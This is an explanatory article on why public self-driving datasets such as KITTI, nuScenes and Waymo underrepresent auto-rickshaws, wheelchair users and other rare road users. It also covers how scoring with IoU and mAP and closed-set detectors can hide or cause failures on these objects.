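# Region-specific vehicles and unusual rider combinations missing from public driving datasets

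## Driving datasets, object detectors and how they are scored

A self-driving car finds the vehicles and people around it with an object detector, a program that marks each object with a box and gives it a category. The detector learns from traffic recordings in which people have already drawn and labeled the boxes. Much of the published research relies on a few public collections of these recordings, and the best-known ones come from a handful of cities in Germany, the United States and Singapore.

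A closed-set detector can only assign objects to a fixed set of categories, called its class list. Suppose a car's detector has three categories, car, pedestrian and cyclist, and the car pulls up behind an auto-rickshaw, the motorised three-wheeled taxi also called a tuk-tuk. The auto-rickshaw has a roof and a windscreen like a car, but it is much shorter and narrower, with open sides and a single front wheel. The detector may box it as a car, box it or its driver as something else on the list, or output nothing there. The auto-rickshaw is a region-specific vehicle, meaning a type that is common in some countries and almost absent in others.

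### What a driving dataset contains

The data in a driving dataset come from a car that carries cameras and LiDAR through ordinary traffic. The cameras take colour images. The LiDAR sends out laser pulses and measures the distance to whatever reflects them, which produces a cloud of 3D points. Annotators then draw a bounding box around each object that their instructions cover, either a rectangle in the image or a cuboid in the point cloud, and choose a label from the class list. An upright cuboid takes seven numbers: three for its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for the direction it faces.

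The publisher divides the recordings into splits. Researchers fit a detector on the training split, tune it on a validation split if there is one, and compare it with other detectors on the test split. To keep the comparison fair, publishers usually withhold the test split's labelled boxes and score submissions on their own server, as Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun did for KITTI (*Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?*, 2012).

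KITTI was the first large dataset to combine several sensors with 3D boxes. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues report in *Vision meets Robotics* that they recorded it by driving a Volkswagen station wagon with four cameras and a laser scanner in and around Karlsruhe, in daytime, on five days in September and October 2011. Each laser scan has about 120,000 points. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Kitti* lists 80,256 labelled objects in the detection benchmark. Other papers give a figure of 200,000 boxes, which agrees with the "> 200k annotations" that Geiger and colleagues announced for the detection tasks as a whole.

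The company nuTonomy, later renamed Motional, released the full nuScenes dataset in March 2019. To build it, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (*nuScenes*, 2019) drove two small electric cars through Boston and Singapore. They chose 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds by hand from about 15 hours of driving, looking for busy junctions, construction sites, dangerous situations and rare classes such as ambulances and animals. Annotators labelled two frames per second. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), some of whom helped build nuScenes, still describe it in *nuScenes Revisited* as the standard benchmark for many self-driving tasks.

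Waymo, which runs robotaxis, published the Waymo Open Dataset in the same year. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes the original release, which has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each, mostly from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, with labels at ten frames per second. Of these scenes, 798 are for training, 202 for validation and 150 for testing. Waymo now lists 2,030 segments in this perception dataset and names Los Angeles, Detroit and Seattle as further locations. A separate motion dataset adds 103,354 segments, but its 3D boxes come from a model trained on the perception dataset.

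| Dataset | Released | Recorded in | Labelled LiDAR frames | 3D boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 2012 | Karlsruhe area, Germany | about 15,000 | 80,000 or 200,000, depending on the count |
| nuScenes | 2019 | Boston, Singapore | 40,000 | 1.4 million |
| Waymo Open Dataset, original release | 2019 | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 230,000 | 12 million |

Box counts overstate how many different objects a dataset holds, because the same object gets a new box in every labelled frame. In the original Waymo release, Sun and colleagues counted 67,000 3D boxes around cyclists, but only 620 tracked cyclists, an average of about 108 boxes each. The same release has 60,000 tracked vehicles.

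The splits also limit what a test score can measure. In nuScenes, the training and test scenes come from the same districts. Fong and colleagues defend this for robotaxis that serve a fixed area, but also cite a finding that over 80% of the validation and test samples lie within five metres of a training sample. Sun and colleagues set aside separate areas for their test scenes, which is a stricter check, but those areas are still in the United States. If a kind of vehicle is missing from the streets where a team recorded, it is missing from both the training and test data, so a detector that cannot handle it scores no lower.

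### From sensor readings to boxes

PointPillars, a LiDAR detector that both the nuScenes and the Waymo teams used as a baseline, works in the usual way. In the Waymo version, it sorts the points into a grid seen from above, 512 cells by 512, each a third of a metre wide. A neural network summarises the points in each cell and then processes the grid much as it would an image. At each position the network starts from template boxes, called anchors, and for each one it outputs a class score and corrections to the position, size and heading. The vehicle template is 4.73 metres long, 2.08 wide and 1.77 high, and the pedestrian template is 0.90 by 0.86 by 1.71.

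Training compares these outputs with the annotators' boxes and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The network normally learns to output no box where annotators drew none.

For each frame, the detector produces a list of objects, each with a box, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Camera-based detectors produce the same kind of list from images. Most entries have low scores, so the engineer sets a threshold and discards everything below it. Sun and colleagues, for instance, ignored detections with a score below 0.2 when feeding them to a program that tracks objects over time. Raising the threshold removes false alarms, but it also removes real objects with low scores.

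### IoU, precision and recall

To score a detector, one first has to decide whether a predicted box counts as having found a real object. The common measure is intersection over union:

IoU = (area or volume that both boxes share) ÷ (area or volume that they cover together)

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose an auto-rickshaw is 2.6 metres long and 1.3 metres wide, and the detector places the uncorrected vehicle template around it. Seen from above, the auto-rickshaw covers 3.38 square metres and the template covers 9.84, so the IoU is 0.34. Sun and colleagues required 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.5 for a pedestrian, so this box would fail even though it encloses the auto-rickshaw completely. A working detector would normally shrink the template to fit the points.

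The same position error also lowers IoU more for small objects. For a car of the template's size, a predicted box half a metre too far forward has an IoU of 0.81, and the detection passes. The same error on the pedestrian template gives 0.29, and the detection fails. To avoid this problem with camera-based detectors, which often get distances wrong, Caesar and colleagues matched boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground instead.

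A prediction that matches a real object is a true positive. A prediction that matches nothing is a false positive, and a real object without a matching prediction is a false negative. Two ratios follow:

- Precision = true positives ÷ all predictions
- Recall = true positives ÷ all real objects

In a test set with 100 pedestrians, a detector might output 80 boxes at a confidence threshold of 0.5, of which 72 match a pedestrian. Its precision is then 90% (72 of 80) and its recall is 72% (72 of 100). At a threshold of 0.2, it might output 120 boxes, of which 84 match, so precision falls to 70% and recall rises to 84%. Each threshold gives one point on a precision-recall curve.

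### Average precision and what the mean can hide

Average precision, or AP, condenses that curve into one number for one class. It is the area under the curve, which Sun and colleagues write on a scale of 0 to 100 as

AP = 100 × ∫₀¹ max{p(r′) : r′ ≥ r} dr

Here p(r′) is the precision at recall r′. Taking the maximum assigns each recall level the best precision at that level or any higher one, which smooths out dips in the curve. A detector scores 100 only if it finds every object and raises no false alarms.

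Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average of AP over all scored classes. Some benchmarks also average over several matching standards. For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues use four centre-distance thresholds, from half a metre to four metres. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025), which uses traffic cameras in Bengaluru, reports mAP at an IoU of 0.50, where a loosely placed box counts as a match; at 0.75, where the box must fit closely; and as an average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The same detector can therefore have several mAPs on the same images, and a score of 60 on one benchmark is hard to compare with a score of 60 on another.

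The mean gives every class equal weight, however many objects it has. That helps rare classes, but it does not protect them. Take ten classes, nine with an AP of 80 and one with an AP of 5:

mAP = (9 × 80 + 5) ÷ 10 = 72.5

The mean would have been 80 if the tenth class had matched the others. The detector misses nearly every object in that class, which lowers the mean by 7.5 points, but a modest improvement in the other nine classes could make up the difference.

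Similarly, two detectors in the early nuScenes results had almost the same mAP but very different scores on individual classes. PointPillars, which uses lidar, had a mAP of 30.5, and MonoDIS, which uses only cameras, had 30.4. PointPillars scored 68.4 on cars and 1.1 on bicycles, while MonoDIS scored 47.8 and 24.5. Caesar and colleagues point out that a bicycle is thin and returns few laser points, and that the MonoDIS team deliberately showed their detector more examples of rare classes during training. Detectors have improved a great deal since 2019, so these figures don't reflect current accuracy, but a mean can still conceal a low score on one class. KITTI ranks each class separately instead of averaging them, but Fong and colleagues observe that most papers then compared results only for cars.

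### Three kinds of rarity

Researchers often call all of this a long tail, meaning that a few categories or appearances make up most of the data while many others each occur rarely. The term covers three situations that need different remedies.

A *rare class* is in the class list but has few labelled examples. In nuScenes, the most common class has about 10,000 times as many annotations as the least common one. In KITTI, which has fewer, broader classes, the ratio is 36. Counting labels reveals which classes are rare, and if the benchmark scores a rare class, its AP measures how well a detector finds it.

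Such a count does not show *within-class rarity*, which means unusual examples of a common category, such as an oddly shaped truck among millions of boxes labelled "vehicle". *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo, 2022) gives irregularly shaped vehicles and pedestrians in Halloween costumes as examples. It compares a detector trained entirely on human labels with one for which a program supplied many of the labels. The two performed about equally on common vehicles. On rare ones, such as large vehicles, the AP was 60.18 for the first detector and 43.59 for the second, a gap that the score for all vehicles would largely hide.

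Jiang and colleagues also distinguish rare objects from hard ones. A car that is far away or mostly hidden is hard to detect because it returns so few laser points that more training examples would help little. An unfamiliar vehicle in plain view a few metres ahead, such as the auto-rickshaw at the start of this section, is rare but not hard, because the sensors record it well and the detector lacks only examples.

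In the remaining case, the class list has no name for the category. The category has no label count or AP, so neither statistic can reveal the problem. More recordings will not add the category unless someone also changes the list or how annotators apply it.

The same object can fall under any of these headings, depending on the dataset's list of classes. An auto-rickshaw has no class in a dataset that labels only cars, pedestrians and cyclists. If annotators label it as part of a broad "vehicle" class, it is an unusual vehicle. If they give it its own class in a city with few auto-rickshaws, that class is rare.

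Sharma and colleagues had student volunteers label 26,646 images from about 2,800 traffic cameras in Bengaluru, using 14 classes. Two-wheelers, auto-rickshaws and hatchbacks were the most common. The team favoured crowded images and images on which several detectors disagreed, so the counts don't show the exact mix of traffic, but they leave little doubt that auto-rickshaws are common there. A larger release of 45,986 images followed. Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues (2026) state in *BMD-45*, the paper presenting it, that existing benchmarks lack auto-rickshaws. This is true of the class lists of KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo, but not of two older Indian datasets that the paper also discusses.

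The Bengaluru data also have a long tail, but with different vehicles in it. How well the detectors trained on the team's 2025 images found a vehicle depended on both the number of examples and how closely it resembled other classes. They did poorly on minibuses, which are scarce in the data, probably in part because a minibus looks like a bus. Vans and tempo travellers, a type of Indian passenger van, were also scarce, but the detectors found them reliably because of their distinctive shape. The detectors did less well on hatchbacks, which were plentiful but resemble other cars.

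## How vehicles and road users drop out of a dataset

A pushcart or a wheelchair user on a city street can be missing from a benchmark in three ways. The recording car may never pass them. If it does, the annotators may have no label for them, or only a broad one. If the annotators do have a label, the benchmark may leave it out of the score.

### Which streets the cars record

Recording teams drive where they have a car, staff and permission to work, usually near their own offices. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago recorded KITTI around Karlsruhe. nuTonomy began a trial of self-driving taxis in 2016 in One North, a district of Singapore, and Fong and colleagues report that the company later recorded nuScenes with the same vehicles. Scale AI, which labelled the dataset, lists the recording districts as One North, Queenstown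 and Holland Village in Singapore and the Seaport in Boston.

These robotaxis relied on detailed maps, so nuTonomy had to map a district before its cars could drive themselves there. A vehicle common only in an unmapped part of Singapore therefore had little chance of appearing in the dataset. The mapping cars avoided rain and, where possible, rush hour, but the dataset's scenes include both rain and dense traffic.

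Drawing 3D boxes by hand is slow and expensive, which narrows the selection further. The nuScenes team favoured rare classes when it chose scenes, but it could choose only from what 83 drives had recorded. For nuImages, a companion dataset of 93,000 labelled camera images, the team drew on nearly 500 drives. It picked about three quarters of the images because a detector's predictions for them were uncertain, with a focus on rare classes, bad weather and night, and sampled the rest evenly.

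The time of day also affects which road users a dataset captures. KITTI has no night scenes. nuScenes does, but Caesar and colleagues note that its night scenes contain very few objects and that annotators find poorly visible objects harder to label. They tested three detectors on parts of the validation set. Compared with the whole set, mAP was 36% to 58% lower at night, but only 1% to 8% lower in Singapore. The Singapore result is weak evidence about countries missing from the data, since the training scenes also included Singapore.

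Companies hold far more data than they publish. Waymo describes its open dataset as only a fraction of the data it uses to train its own driving system, and its *FAQ* rules out using the dataset to judge how any real vehicle performs. A gap in a public dataset therefore mainly affects the researchers and smaller companies that depend on it, and does not prove that a robotaxi's training data has the same gap.

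### How likely a rare object is to appear

Suppose that a certain kind of vehicle is visible in one image in 10,000, and that a team labels 15,000 images, about as many as KITTI has. If each image were an independent sample of the same traffic, then:

- Expected number of images with the vehicle = 15,000 × 1/10,000 = 1.5
- Probability that no image has it = (1 − 1/10,000)^15,000 ≈ e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22

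The vehicle would be absent from the dataset about 22% of the time. For a 95% chance of at least one example, the team would need about 30,000 images. To expect 1,000 examples, which is still few for training a detector, it would need 10 million images.

Images from a moving car are not independent, however, because a vehicle in one frame is usually still there in the next. Suppose each encounter fills ten consecutive frames. The expected number of images is still 1.5, but the expected number of encounters is only 0.15, so the chance of recording none is e^(−0.15), or 86%. The few teams that did record the vehicle would have ten or twenty nearly identical images of it.

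Many of the labelled boxes in a driving dataset can come from the same vehicle. *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card, lists 49 boxes for ambulances. nuScenes labels two frames per second, so an ambulance that stays in view for a whole 20-second scene gets about 40 boxes. All 49 could therefore come from two ambulances.

The calculation also assumes a fixed rate of one in 10,000, but the rate depends on the street. Every large city has wheelchair users, so more driving will eventually record more of them. The rate for auto-rickshaws in Karlsruhe is close to zero, so even a hundred times as many images from there would hardly help.

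### What annotators may call it

KITTI has eight classes: car, van, truck, tram, pedestrian, sitting person, cyclist and "misc". Geiger and colleagues give trailers and Segways as examples of "misc". An e-scooter would probably also go there, as would an auto-rickshaw, unless the annotator took it for a small car or van. A wheelchair user could plausibly be labelled as a pedestrian, a sitting person or "misc".

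Waymo's list for boxes is even shorter, with only vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and sign. Nobody can find auto-rickshaws or e-scooter riders by label, whichever of these classes they are given. Waymo also labels individual pixels and laser points in part of the data, using one list of 28 classes and another of 23. Both lists separate motorcyclists from people on bicycles, but neither has a class for three-wheelers, wheelchairs or e-scooters. The 23-class list has "other vehicle", and the 28-class list has "other large vehicle".

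The 23 classes of nuScenes are much more detailed, and the annotator instructions published with the dataset's software cover all three of these cases:

- **Three-wheelers:** Light three-wheeled vehicles with a roof and open sides, which the instructions describe as common in Asia, count as motorcycles. An auto-rickshaw fits that description.
- **Wheelchairs:** These have their own class, and the box includes the person sitting in the chair.
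- **E-scooters:** A scooter that people ride standing up goes under "personal mobility", together with skateboards and Segways. A scooter with a seat, such as a Vespa, is a motorcycle.

Another class covers objects that a pedestrian pushes or pulls, such as wheelbarrows and shopping carts. A street vendor's pushcart would fit best in this class.

nuScenes labels three-wheelers as motorcycles, so any auto-rickshaws in the dataset are among its 12,617 motorcycle boxes and can't be counted separately. There are probably very few, since the nuScenes team recorded in Boston and Singapore. A detector trained on these labels would learn to label auto-rickshaws as motorcycles, but would have almost no examples to learn from.

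Sometimes the right label depends on more than an object's appearance. *Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2023) reprints the nuImages instructions for barriers. Annotators box a metal, concrete or water barrier if it was placed temporarily to redirect traffic, but not if it is permanent. A concrete block can therefore be labeled in one image while an identical block is treated as background in another.

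Other datasets divide the classes differently. *Mixed Signals* (2025) gives electric scooters, hoverboards and Segways their own class but groups mopeds with motorcycles. *BadODD* (2024), a dataset from Bangladesh, defines classes mainly by number of wheels, power source and size, so that newly built vehicles will fit an existing class. This separates motorised auto-rickshaws from pedal-driven three-wheelers. *SearchAD* (2026), a dataset for finding rare objects in driving images, has annotators mark wheelchairs even when they are empty, and warns them about similar-looking objects such as wheeled walking frames, pushchairs and shopping trolleys.

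A catch-all class at least records that something was there. *SemanticKITTI* (2019), which gave every laser point in a set of KITTI recordings a class, told annotators to use "other-vehicle" when a vehicle was unclear or had no class of its own. This was partly because annotators hid the points they had finished, and unlabelled points would have got in the way. The label also makes it possible to divide the class up later.

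Some objects have no bounding box at all. *MicroVision* (2026), a dataset of pedestrians, cyclists and small vehicles such as e-scooters, left out mopeds and large cargo cycles because they appeared too rarely and would have unbalanced the classes. nuScenes deleted every box that contained no LiDAR or radar points, on the grounds that the object was probably hidden or far away. This rule applies to all classes, but a small or thin object returns fewer points than a car at the same distance, so it is more likely to have none and lose its box.

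### Which labels count towards the score

The third loss happens after labelling, when a benchmark leaves some labelled classes out of its scoring. It is easy to overlook because the boxes are still in the files. KITTI's benchmark scores only cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and labelling a van as a car doesn't change a detector's score. Waymo's main detection ranking covers vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, but not signs.

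For the nuScenes benchmark, Caesar and colleagues reduced 23 labelled classes to 10 scored ones by merging similar classes and removing those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. The table combines their mapping with the box counts from the data card.

| Labelled class | 3D boxes | Scored as |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 493,322 | car |
| Adult | 208,240 | pedestrian |
| Barrier | 152,087 | barrier |
| Traffic cone | 97,959 | traffic cone |
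| Truck | 88,519 | truck |
| Trailer | 24,860 | trailer |
| Pushable or pullable object | 24,605 | not scored |
| Construction vehicle | 14,671 | construction vehicle |
| Rigid bus | 14,501 | bus |
| Motorcycle | 12,617 | motorcycle |
| Bicycle | 11,859 | bicycle |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | pedestrian |
| Debris | 3,016 | not scored |
| Bicycle rack | 2,713 | not scored |
| Child | 2,066 | pedestrian |
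| Bendy bus | 1,820 | bus |
| Stroller | 1,072 | not scored |
| Animal | 787 | not scored |
| Police officer | 727 | pedestrian |
| Police vehicle | 638 | not scored |
| Wheelchair | 503 | not scored |
| Personal mobility | 395 | not scored |
| Ambulance | 49 | not scored |

These counts add up to 1,166,187 boxes, fewer than the 1.4 million usually given for nuScenes, most likely because they exclude the test scenes. The nine unscored classes make up 2.9% of the counted boxes. Most of these are the 24,605 boxes for pushable and pullable objects. That number is well above the threshold, so the threshold cannot be why the benchmark leaves these objects out.

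Merging a class into a broader one keeps its objects in the score but hides how well a detector finds them. Children make up about 0.9% of the boxes scored as pedestrians. If the share is similar in the test scenes, a detector that missed every child would lose less than one percentage point of pedestrian recall.

Dropping a class can penalize a detector for a sensible answer. Suppose a detector draws a box around a wheelchair user and calls it a pedestrian, which would be sensible for a car that has to stop. The scored data contain no pedestrian there, so unless another pedestrian is close enough to match, the box counts as a false positive and the detector scores worse than one that outputs nothing. Caesar and colleagues made an exception for bicycle racks, where the scoring ignores the whole area because the annotators had not boxed each bicycle.

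Researchers who use the data often shorten the list of classes again. For nuScenes' own tracking benchmark, which tests whether a program can follow objects over time, Caesar and colleagues left out barriers, traffic cones and construction vehicles because they rarely move, leaving seven classes. *SalienDet* (2023), which used nuImages, merged emergency vehicles into cars, bicycle racks into bicycles, and debris with pushable objects. It dropped animals because there were so few.

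### Counting people in existing datasets

Most driving datasets don't record whether a pedestrian is a child or uses a wheelchair, so someone has to go back to the images to find out. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) did this for more than 90,000 people and 50,000 vehicles in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*. The study, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and Spanish partners, covers people in six datasets (KITTI, nuImages, BDD100K from the United States, CityPersons and EuroCity Persons from Europe, and Tsinghua-Daimler from Beijing) and vehicles in the first three, but it does not cover Waymo.

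The team added details such as age group, means of transport and type of vehicle to existing boxes, but did not search for people whom the original annotators had missed. It used only person boxes of more than 6,000 pixels and vehicle boxes of more than 8,000, so that these details would be visible. Five annotators first labelled a small set of images together and discussed their disagreements. All five then labelled the same 5,400 people and 3,000 vehicles so that the team could measure how often they agreed. Each remaining object went to a single annotator.

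| Share of labelled people | KITTI | Tsinghua-Daimler | CityPersons | EuroCity Persons | BDD100K | nuImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 2.71% | 0.32% | 2.34% | 1.32% | 0.94% | 0.95% |
| Wheelchair users | 0% | 0% | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| Personal mobility users | 0% | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.13% | 0.14% | 0.44% |

If each dataset contributed the planned number of people, these percentages come to about 60 wheelchair users among 90,000 people, roughly 10 of them in nuImages. "Personal mobility" here means devices such as electric scooters, hoverboards and Segways. Some recordings, such as KITTI's from 2011, predate shared e-scooters, which may partly explain the low figures.

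The size limit probably lowers the share of children somewhat, because a child's box is smaller than an adult's at the same distance. Annotators also marked people as children only if they were clearly children, up to about age 12. For nuImages, at least, the share is close to the 0.9% from the nuScenes boxes.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues call children, wheelchair users and personal mobility users extremely underrepresented. They did not count who was on the streets, so they cannot distinguish groups that the datasets miss from groups that were rarely there. This distinction matters for judging fairness but matters less for training a detector, since 10 examples are too few either way.

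The mix of vehicles differs widely between datasets. Cars make up 87% of the labelled vehicles in KITTI, 85% in BDD100K and 63% in nuImages. KITTI has no labelled motorcycles, while they make up 0.3% of the vehicles in BDD100K and 4.8% in nuImages. The study's own class list of car, van, truck, bus, motorcycle and "other" also has no separate class for auto-rickshaws. It therefore provides almost no data on region-specific vehicles, although its figures on wheelchair users are good.

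### Why the makers chose these lists

The nuScenes team can fairly claim to have done more for diversity than its predecessors. Fong and colleagues point out that the data comes from two countries with different climates, types of vehicle and sides of the road. They also argue that its broad range of classes lets researchers work on rare ones. The labels do include rare classes, and some later benchmarks score the ones that the official benchmark leaves out.

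Annotators also apply coarse categories more consistently, which is a good argument for using them. In the Joint Research Centre study, which offers some evidence of this, five annotators agreed on the type of vehicle 91% of the time, but on the type of car (small, medium, large, pickup and so on) only 70% of the time. They agreed 95% of the time on people's means of transport, which includes wheelchairs and personal mobility devices. Few of those people used a wheelchair, so the figure mostly reflects how well annotators told pedestrians from cyclists. Still, a wheelchair is usually easier to recognise than the difference between a medium and a large car, so consistency seems a weak reason for leaving wheelchairs off a list of categories.

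The case for not scoring very rare classes is stronger. The counts in the nuScenes table appear to cover 850 scenes, and the test set has another 150. At the same rate, the test set would have about nine ambulance boxes, possibly all of the same ambulance. A detector's AP for ambulances would then depend largely on whether it recognised that one vehicle. With 11 equally weighted classes instead of 10, a swing from 0 to 100 in that AP would move the mAP by 9 points, enough to reorder a ranking. Even pooled, the unscored classes other than pushable objects would not have met the threshold, because they have only 9,173 boxes in total.

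The dataset's makers could have avoided penalizing models for detecting wheelchair users by counting them as pedestrians, as they did with children and police officers, or by having the scoring ignore them, as it does with bicycle racks. They could also have published separate scores for rare classes, with a warning about the small samples, and left those classes out of the mean. Fong and colleagues explain that they wanted a single main ranking because KITTI's many separate rankings had let researchers pick the result that suited them, and that they kept finer breakdowns off the default view for simplicity.

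They write that future datasets should focus even more on rare situations, which they say cause most accidents in autonomous driving.

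## What a detector does with a vehicle it was not trained on

A closed-set detector may miss an auto-rickshaw or label it as a car or motorcycle. It may also output several overlapping boxes, a box of the wrong size, or a label that changes from one frame to the next. These errors have different causes. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) reports that most deployed detectors are still closed-set, so the errors remain a practical concern.

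### How candidate boxes become detections

Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, took apart two camera-based detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, to find the step at which each one loses an object. Both detectors work in the same order:

1. A neural network turns the image into a grid of features, which are numbers that describe the shapes and textures in each region.
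2. The detector lays candidate boxes over the grid. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Faster R-CNN passes on the 1,000 candidates that seem most likely to contain an object, while RetinaNet passes on all 163,206.
3. The detector corrects each box, and a classifier scores it for every class on the list and for "background".
4. After discarding low scores, the detector removes duplicates: within each class, it keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it heavily, typically with an IoU above 0.5. Engineers call this non-maximum suppression.

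A detector can miss an object in five ways: it proposes no box that fits the object, it moves a well-placed box off the object, it assigns the wrong class, it classifies the object as background, or it discards a well-placed box in favor of a badly placed one. Miller and colleagues identified these failures for objects that the detectors had been trained to find, but an unfamiliar vehicle goes through the same steps.

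Whether the detector reports an auto-rickshaw, and as which class, largely depends on the scores in step 3. In Faster R-CNN, the scores for one candidate add up to 1 across the trained classes and background, with no score for "some other vehicle". Suppose the classes are car, pedestrian and cyclist, and a well-placed candidate gets 0.45 for car, 0.10 for cyclist, 0.05 for pedestrian and 0.40 for background. The detector outputs a car if the threshold is 0.4 and nothing if it is 0.5.

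Engineers usually choose the threshold that gives the best mAP on test images of the known classes, as *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes. If those images contain no auto-rickshaws, engineers choose the threshold without testing how it affects the detector's output on them.

### Why the detector may output nothing

If an object appears in the training images without a box, the detector learns to treat it as background. *Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals* (2022) explains that the classifier trains on every pixel, so it learns to reject these unlabeled objects. Sometimes the box is missing because an annotator overlooked the object, and sometimes because the class list excludes it. For example, a researcher who trains only on the ten scored classes of nuScenes would normally leave out the boxes for pushable and pullable objects, so the detector would learn carts and similar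 objects as background.

*Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020) reports an experiment that measured this effect by withholding the labels of some objects and comparing how often the detector found each object just before and just after training on its image. The detector found labelled objects more often afterwards and unlabelled ones less often, because the training had just penalised it for boxing objects without labels. The detection rate for unlabelled objects still rose over the first five passes through the data, because the detector kept learning from labelled objects of the same class. A pushcart in nuScenes has no labelled counterparts among the ten scored classes, so its detection rate would benefit much less from this.

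*Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) notes that many objects have no label even in COCO, a large, densely annotated collection of everyday photographs with boxes for 80 categories. To keep a detector from learning these objects as background, the researchers enlarged a small patch of each image to fill the frame and pasted the labelled objects onto it. They used a small patch because it is less likely to contain an unlabelled object.

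Auto-rickshaws are almost certainly absent from KITTI's recordings, so a detector trained on KITTI has not learned to reject them in particular. An object that never appears in training may therefore be easier to detect than one that appears often without a label, particularly if it looks somewhat like a car. The detector may still give an auto-rickshaw a low score because its features match no class well. In Faster R-CNN, the network that ranks candidates also learned from labelled boxes, and it may rank an unfamiliar shape below the 1,000 candidates it keeps. This is less of a risk in RetinaNet, which keeps every candidate.

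### Why it may call the auto-rickshaw a car or a motorcycle

Detectors often label an unfamiliar object as the known class it most resembles. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) gives examples from everyday photographs. Detectors that had no class for goats labelled one as a cow, and a bed as a sofa. Different detectors labelled a giraffe, which does not closely resemble any of the known animals, as a cow, sheep, dog or horse.

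The label a detector gives an auto-rickshaw probably depends on the view. The windscreen and roof resemble a car's from the front, while the open side, with a driver holding handlebars, looks more like a scooter. Whether the label is an error depends on the dataset's class list. "Vehicle" would be correct in Waymo and "motorcycle" in nuScenes, but both would be wrong in a dataset that labels auto-rickshaws separately.

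A wrong label does less harm than a missed detection if the car only has to stop. The label matters more for predicting what the object will do next, since an auto-rickshaw can make turns and fit through gaps that a car cannot.

### Why one vehicle may get several boxes

Duplicate removal compares boxes only within the same class. Suppose one candidate covering the whole auto-rickshaw scores 0.55 for car, and another in nearly the same place scores 0.52 for motorcycle. If the score threshold is 0.5, the detector keeps both and outputs two vehicles instead of one. This rarely happens with an ordinary car, because nearly all the neighbouring candidates get the same label.

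The detector may also keep boxes around parts of the vehicle. If a "car" box covers the whole auto-rickshaw and a smaller "car" box inside it covers the front 45%, their IoU is 0.45. That is below the usual limit of 0.5, so the detector keeps both. It may add a third box for the driver, who is visible through the open side. If the partial box is slightly larger, so that the IoU is above 0.5, and it scores higher than the full box, the detector deletes the full box and keeps the partial one.

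Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Proposals*, describe a closely related problem in open-set detectors, which have an additional label for unknown objects. These detectors often label some candidate boxes on an object as a known class and others, in nearly the same position, as unknown. Moving a box slightly can flip its label. Non-maximum suppression does not resolve the conflict, so Tang and colleagues group overlapping boxes into one region and classify the region as a whole. Their evidence concerns conflicts between "known" and "unknown" rather than between "car" and "motorcycle", but both kinds of conflict arise because the detector labels each candidate separately.

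### Why the label or the box may flicker

Many detectors also process each frame separately. In the example above, the auto-rickshaw scored 0.45 for car. A change of angle, a shadow or camera noise could raise that to 0.52 in the next frame and lower it to 0.43 in the one after. With a threshold of 0.5, the box would appear and then vanish. If two classes have similar scores, the box may stay while its label alternates between them. *Bridging Images and Videos* (2022) lists this switching between similar categories as a common failure in tracking objects from a long class list.

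Detections of familiar objects flicker too. Thiruvathukal (2022), in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, found that modern detectors' consistency across video frames ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%, depending on the video dataset. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, tested three detectors on groups of video frames that look alike to people. The small differences between frames caused both wrong labels and badly placed boxes, and lowered mAP by a median of 14 points. These figures cover classes that the detectors had learned. Detections of an unfamiliar vehicle would probably flicker more, because their scores are more likely to lie near the threshold.

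Tracking programs can compensate for some missed detections, but they can also make the problem worse. To avoid reacting to false alarms, a tracker may wait for several detections before it reports a new object. If it needs three in a row and the detector finds a car in 95% of frames, the chance of detecting the car in three consecutive frames is 0.95³, or 86%. For an auto-rickshaw found in 60% of frames, it is 0.6³, or 22%. These numbers are only a rough guide because real frames are not independent, but they show how a moderate loss per frame can become a long delay.

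*Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, keeps a confirmed object's box for at most two consecutive frames in which the detector runs but misses the object. In pilot tests, allowing five or eight missed frames lowered accuracy because old boxes stayed on screen after they had stopped matching anything. The rule applies to objects that recently had high scores, so it may do little for an auto-rickshaw that never had one.

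### Why the box may have the wrong size

A LiDAR scan usually covers only the sides of a vehicle that face the sensor. When the sensor is behind the vehicle, its pulses hit the tailgate and perhaps part of one side, so the detector has to estimate the length from similar vehicles in its training data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, found that errors in this estimate cause most of the drop in accuracy when a detector trained in one country is used in another.

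They point to the Ford F-Series, a pickup 5.3 metres long. Suppose it is 2.0 metres wide, and a detector trained in Germany draws a box of 3.9 by 1.6 metres, about the size of an average car in KITTI. Even if the box lies entirely inside the pickup's outline, as seen from above, the overlap is too small:

- Area that both share = 3.9 × 1.6 = 6.24 square metres
- Area that they cover together = 5.3 × 2.0 = 10.6 square metres
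- IoU = 6.24 ÷ 10.6 = 0.59

At the usual threshold of 0.7 for cars, this counts as both a miss and a false positive, even though the detector found the pickup and classified it correctly.

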